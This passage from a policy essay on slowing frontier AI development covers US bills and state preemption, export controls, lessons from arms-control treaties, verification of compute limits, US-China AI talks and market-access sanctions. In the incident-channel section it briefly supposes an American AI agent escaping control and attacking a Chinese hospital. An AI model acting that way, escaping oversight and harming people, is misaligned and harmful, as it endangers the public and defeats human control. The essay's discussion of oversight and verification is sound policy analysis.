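Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, who may hope to be invited back. In June, Anthropic proposed a framework that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that no developer could choose the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei's November proposal compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who do not need a bank's invitation. Only a statute could place evaluators at a developer that did not want them.

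### The new Congress and the dispute over state law

None of the federal bills had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and it does not appear to have received a vote since. Sanders and Casar had not formally introduced their ban by mid-September, and Casar was still promoting it on 30 November in a reply to Amodei. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

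They will do so in a very different Congress. Lau and colleagues report that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote. Members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by Moran.

Those majorities are not enough for Democrats to pass a law alone. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so they would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, the next speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect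 their own powers. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

The hardest bargain may be over preemption, where federal law overrides state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits, and incident reports. Its sponsors want to avoid 50 different sets of rules. A single national rule suits a slowdown because developers could not escape it by moving to another state, and each would know that its American rivals faced the same limit.

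Preemption is dangerous if the federal rule is weak or nobody enforces it, because states could no longer fill the gap and developers would go from facing small penalties to facing none. The three areas do not mention limits on the pace of development, so a state might still be able to set one, but it could have trouble requiring the audits needed to enforce it.

According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would override only state laws that are less strict. Her version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The bill would then be stronger but have less Republican support, and she would need Republican votes in the Senate.

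Developers also disagree about preemption. OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules in June, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified preemption in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors its other provisions depended on. A law in that form could override the states' rules before the federal ones worked. Anthropic's June framework accepted preemption if the federal rules were at least as strict as the state laws they replaced. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of developers' liability for the harm they cause.

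States may act before Congress does. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and won full control of six more state governments in November. A state could pass a waiting period and apply it to every developer that sells there, including those based elsewhere. Its effect on the pace of development would depend on the state's share of the market and on whether state inspectors could enter laboratories in other states.

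## What can replace an enforcer between countries

A country that leads in AI can slow down without anyone's agreement until its rivals catch up. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead" in his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. To slow down for longer, the country needs an agreement that its rivals will keep for their own reasons, since no court can compel them.

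### How long one country can slow down alone

The answer depends on the size of the lead, and published estimates measure different things. The 2025 essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put America's total computing power at ten times China's and equated this with a lead of one to two years. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a much smaller gap between finished models, which fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months according to Stanford's AI Index. These percentages compare scores on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. Nobody can convert them into months, and users' votes are weak evidence of the abilities that worry governments.

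A more recent comparison covers one dangerous ability, exploiting software. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026, and in October it said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched them at this. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so anyone can download it. The open-weight lag on this ability was therefore about eight months at most, or four months counting from Mythos's general release in June. China is further behind in making chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China's chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

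The table shows how many months the leading country could slow down before a rival caught up, if the rival kept advancing at the leader's former pace.

| Lead | Complete stop | Half speed | Two-thirds speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 24 months | 24 | 48 | 72 |

A 90-day waiting period would slow progress to roughly two-thirds speed if each new model doubled the pace of research. Even the shortest of these periods could be useful. Carlsmith weighs the benefits of delay against its harms, mainly the deaths and disasters that a safe superintelligence might have prevented in the meantime. He estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing control of AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. But a government that fears its rival would want to resume well before its lead ran out.

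### Followers that learn from the leader

The table assumes that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the leader's, but a follower can train its models on a stronger model's answers (distillation), copy published research, or steal secrets. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow" and says that most advances in one country soon reach the other. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology.

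If much of China's progress comes from American work, a US slowdown would slow China too. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and both countries gain one month of progress per month. Half of China's progress comes from its own research and half from learning from American models. As the gap narrows, the contribution from American models shrinks in proportion, because China has less left to copy.

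- If the United States stops, China takes nearly 17 months to catch up instead of 12.
- If the United States goes at half speed, China never quite catches up. After two years, the gap is still more than four months, whereas an independent rival would have closed it completely.

The 50% share is invented, and no one has a reliable figure for the real one. The effect would also be weaker if China could do more of its own research once copying became less useful. Still, the calculation shows why a leader may lose much less of its lead by slowing moderately than by stopping completely. Better security also helps preserve the lead, since it reduces how much a follower can copy.

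### What export controls add

A country with fewer chips can make up for them with better algorithms. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A follower whose algorithms start out as good as the leader's, and whose supply of chips stays the same, would then need the following times to match a leader that had stopped:

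| Leader's advantage in computing power | Months to catch up | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | 5 to 14 |
| 10 times | 27 | 17 to 47 |
| 30 times | 39 | 25 to 69 |

Export controls allow a longer slowdown by limiting a rival's computing power. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce this to 10 times, and a proposed relaxation of the controls would reduce it to about 2. According to the table, the leader would lose about a year and a half if the ratio fell from 10 to 2.

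The government has since both relaxed and tightened the controls. Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, but Bessent sees few orders. On 16 November, the Commerce Department acted against Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now require licences, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

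Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for verifiable limits on Chinese AI. It would have to offer something Beijing wants, and the weak demand for the H200 suggests that this chip would win few concessions. President Trump has talked of selling China the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. If he sells them without asking for limits in return, he gives up leverage.

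The controls hinder later agreements by encouraging China to build its own chips, which American officials would find harder to count. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures.

### Whether regulation forfeits the race

Many politicians and companies argue that the United States should win the AI race with China first and write safety rules later, from a position of strength. Abiri calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes its three assumptions, which are that a lead will last, that rules slow developers down considerably, and that getting ahead makes a country safer overall. He argues that capabilities spread within months, that clear rules can attract investment, and that a race without safeguards helps attackers and makes it more likely that someone deploys a system nobody can control.

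His first reply is the most persuasive. The gap between American and Chinese models shrank while American developers were racing, so speed alone did not preserve the American lead. But the same evidence suggests that slowing down alone is risky, because a lead that shrinks during a race may disappear during a pause. His evidence that rules help innovation includes a 15% rise in funding for financial start-ups that joined a regulator's testing scheme, but that scheme helps start-ups launch products, which is very different from a law that stops a developer from training a model.

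*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the cost of existing rules. Testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the price of a $25 billion training run. The essay cites people at AI developers who said that delay and complexity would bring the total closer to 1%. Another round of rules, with outside audits and location checks for chips, might add another 1%. America's advantage would then fall from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. At the rate of progress Carlsmith uses, better algorithms would make up that loss in about a week.

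The essay adds that some safety rules could help the United States in the race. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect their models from theft, and devices that track chips would make smuggling harder. The essay also argues that some opponents of regulation are inconsistent, because they support chip exports that would shrink America's lead far more than regulation would. Its main example is David Sacks.

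These replies are convincing about disclosure and testing, but a law that limited the pace of development would set a country back much more. At two-thirds speed, a country loses four months of progress every year. The essay doesn't defend such a law in one country alone, and it points out that most supporters of a pause want a mutual one. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, accepts that slowing down could give authoritarian governments an advantage and thinks other supporters have been too reluctant to admit it.

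### Agreements that rivals kept

States have limited dangerous technologies without a world government by choosing limits that let each state check whether the others complied and respond if they didn't. Three treaties did this in different ways.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Rivals could detect these tests from far away by their radioactive debris or other signals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and they disagreed about inspecting suspicious tremors. The United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The three countries therefore left underground tests out of the treaty.

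A government that broke the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty would have gained little before its rivals found out and resumed their own tests. Any party could also withdraw with three months' notice, so joining was not a great risk. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the three original parties continued testing underground and kept developing new weapons. France and China refused to join, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

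In the SALT agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers for five years. Each could count the other's silos and watch submarines under construction from satellites, and both promised not to interfere with these observations or conceal launchers. A new silo took so long to build that the other side would have had plenty of time to react. The two governments also set up a commission where officials could raise suspicions privately, so a misunderstanding did not have to become a public accusation.

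The freeze covered launchers because satellites could see them, but satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried. A launcher counted as one even if its missile carried three warheads, and both countries added thousands of warheads over the following years. If an agreement limits only what is easy to count, the parties shift their effort to what it does not limit.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members had to stop importing these chemicals from countries outside the agreement, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to those countries. As more countries joined, outsiders lost more of their market, so staying out became less attractive. A fund created in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every member state of the United Nations eventually joined.

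The Montreal Protocol was easier to keep than a slowdown in AI would be. Manufacturers were developing substitutes, and the United States expected to benefit from cutting its own emissions whatever other countries did. The ozone layer could also survive a five-year delay in catching violators, whereas five years of undetected racing in AI could decide who builds superintelligence. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, began to rise around 2013, but scientists only reported the increase in 2018. The following year they traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

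### What other countries could count

An agreement on AI would need its own equivalent of missile silos. The table compares four possibilities.

| What the agreement limits | How another country could check | How a government could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines | Smuggle chips or make its own |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power supplies and visits | Spread the chips over many small sites |
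| Training runs | Records from the chips, and inspectors | Split a run, or disguise it as work for customers |
| Rate of self-improvement | Evaluators with access to staff, logs and unreleased models | Conceal experiments or understate their results |

Chips and data centres are the easiest to count. A data centre with 100,000 leading chips might use about 140 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city, and is hard to hide from satellites. One with 10,000 chips would need only 14 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary industrial building. But the smaller data centre would need about 290 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which gives other countries more time to find it.

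Better algorithms can undermine a limit on chips, much as putting more warheads on each missile can undermine a limit on launchers. If algorithms halve the computing power a given model needs every eight months, a fixed number of chips can do the work of 2.8 times as many after one year and eight times as many after two. To keep capability constant, the limit would have to fall by about 65% a year. Carlsmith suggests that an agreement could include progressively stricter limits from the start. Governments would then have to agree on a rate of algorithmic progress, which no one can measure precisely.

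A limit on the rate of self-improvement would target the danger more directly, but it is the hardest to check. Even from inside Anthropic, METR could only estimate the acceleration as between 1.3 and 3 times. If two governments had agreed on a maximum of 2, METR could not have told whether Anthropic had exceeded it, and a foreign inspector would probably see much less than METR did.

### How far verification has got

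Researchers have worked out how several of these checks might work. For example, a trusted server can verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second proves the chip is less than 150 kilometres from the server. This could reveal that a chip sold to one country had moved to another, provided the owner couldn't extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from somewhere else.

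In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to verify training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep enough information about the run for an inspector to check that the run could have produced those records. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1% of a country's declared chips had been used for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But sampling cannot find chips that the government never declared, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory.

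Other ideas include chips that connect only to approved machines, or that run below a set speed. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could design limits on computing power that would give its members reasonable confidence for at least a few years. He has much less confidence in stopping algorithmic research, which doesn't require a large facility. To be sure no secret project existed anywhere, governments would need surveillance that he finds frightening in its own right.

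These methods are still mostly proposals. No two rival states appear to have tested one on each other's frontier data centres, and a method that works in a laboratory might fail against a government trying to defeat it. An agreement could start with crude checks that need no new technology, such as counting large data centres and inspecting their electricity supplies, but its limits would have to allow for a wide margin of error.

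Countries also have to respond when they detect cheating. In an earlier example, restraint became an equilibrium once a country had a better than 58% chance of catching a cheat in time to cancel its head start. Resuming the race is one response, but it may come too late if the cheat is close to a decisive breakthrough. Carlsmith says that governments might therefore need to threaten cyberattacks or military strikes on forbidden projects, and could build approved data centres where the other side could destroy them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, part of the 1972 agreements, similarly kept each side vulnerable by limiting its defences against the other's missiles. However, a strike on a data centre could start a war.

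### Why restraint looks easier at home

Carlsmith is more hopeful about restraint within countries than between them, though he is fairly pessimistic about both. He argues that solving coordination problems is one of a state's main purposes. Governments already make airlines and drug companies prove that their products are safe, and they could require AI developers to make a case for safety before each dangerous step.

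This shows that governments can restrain developers, but not that they will. American frontier AI laws still mostly require disclosure. Aviation regulation developed in response to accidents that killed limited numbers of people and from which engineers learned what had gone wrong. A government that waited for a superintelligence accident might not get the chance to apply what it learned.

His argument about secrets is stronger. Under a domestic law, a neutral regulator could read one developer's safety case without passing its methods to competitors, and the developers could otherwise keep competing. An international regulator would have Chinese and American staff, or staff whom one side suspected of working for the other. If the United States showed that regulator how its next model worked, it would have to assume that China would learn the methods too. Secret projects could then use them,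 reducing the extra time the slowdown provided.

Secrecy also makes inspection harder within a country, as the limits that Anthropic placed on METR show. But a domestic regulator with legal powers could demand more information than METR received and keep it confidential, whereas a treaty would not make the US government trust a Chinese inspector with secrets.

A freeze is easier to verify than a gradual slowdown because inspectors can check that a data centre is idle without learning the secrets of how anyone's models work. To approve the next step of a slowdown, they may need to understand both the model and the methods that make it safe. Carlsmith still thinks an agreement should include a way to approve further development, partly because governments are more likely to accept a limit that they can eventually satisfy.

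Carlsmith also expects that a committed government could enforce a ban on some AI research, as governments do with research into biological weapons, though he acknowledges that the temptation to break an AI ban would be greater. The government's commitment matters even more, because officials who believe that China is racing will be less committed to restraining American companies. The case for domestic enforcement therefore depends on the case for restraint between countries.

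That is partly why he warns against assuming that an agreement with China is impossible. If each government is willing to slow as long as the other does, a confident prediction that the other will race can cause a race. But he also considers a government that doesn't believe in the danger, which would race whatever others did and see no benefit in a joint slowdown. According to the 2025 essay about the race with China, most of China's leaders were in roughly this position, because they did not take superintelligence seriously enough to worry about being a year or two behind.

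### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Beijing's public position has since moved closer to the concerns of people who fear losing control of AI. When Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he called for cooperation to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Public statements are easy to make, for governments as for companies, but this one gives negotiators a starting point.

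In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a broader dialogue on AI. TAG24 reports that Bessent wanted it to produce a "protocol" that would, among other things, keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Both governments have an interest in restricting that access even if they keep racing each other.

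Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that the first dialogue took place in September as part of trade talks in the United States. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that Washington uses Trump's term "super intelligence" and Beijing says "AI". Neither mentions a limit on development.

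An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that the United States had not ordered the attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Even California's 24-hour deadline for reporting emergencies may be too long, because an attack on another country could escalate within hours.

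Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China would therefore see an agreement that froze current positions as unfair, while the United States would see one that let China catch up as a concession.

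In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi went a little further. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

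This agreement is much harder to verify than the test ban. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, but they cannot see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. The agreement may still hold, because a government that fears accidental war has its own reasons to keep people in charge. Slowing AI development would require much more of both governments, and Bessent said that American developers must stay ahead.

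The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether it took place or achieved anything. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A limit on AI development would be surprising, since Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

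### Market access as a sanction

Middle powers that build few frontier models, such as Japan, India and the members of the European Union, could act without waiting for the United States and China. One proposal is that they let AI companies sell to them only if the companies obey common safety rules. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, this would reward joining with access to customers.

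The earlier calculation for developers that move abroad can also show how large such a group would have to be. Suppose its members account for a share m of the whole prize and bar any developer that races from their market, leaving it to developers that slow down.

| Choice | Payoff | Payoff if m = 30% | Payoff if m = 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Race alone | 81(1 − m) | 56.7 | 44.6 |
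| Both race | 37.5(1 − m) | 26.3 | 20.6 |
| Slow alone | 9 + 81m | 33.3 | 45.5 |

Slowing is each developer's best move once m exceeds about 40%. When m is between 24% and 40%, the game is chicken, in which each developer wants to race if the other slows but not if the other races. Below 24%, the prisoner's dilemma remains. A small group could therefore reduce the gain from racing without stopping racing.

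The middle powers would need a larger share of the commercial prize if a government also wanted military power. If half of the prize were military, they would need about 80% of the commercial half to reach the same threshold. Excluding a company from their markets would also have little effect if it didn't need their customers. A developer that gives away an open-weight model, perhaps with its government's support, earns nothing from each download, so it loses little if a country bans the model.

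Some middle powers have more leverage as suppliers than as customers. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that produce the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Together, they could make an agreement on computing power much easier to enforce. But governments want to decide for themselves how to use such leverage. In talks with his Chinese counterpart, the Dutch foreign minister opposed a US bill that would tighten limits on exports of chipmaking equipment to China and said export controls are for his country to decide, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Both ministers also supported international rules on the military use of AI.

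The United States might also retaliate. Abiri notes that the Trump administration has pressed allies to deregulate AI, and it could threaten tariffs against countries that excluded American models. Middle powers would also face a prisoner's dilemma of their own, because each would benefit if the others excluded unsafe developers while its own companies kept using the best AI available.

The Montreal Protocol offers a partial answer to that problem. It took effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted. Middle powers could also agree to begin their restrictions only once members made up 40% of the market. No country would then have to give up the most capable models before the group was large enough to change what developers do.
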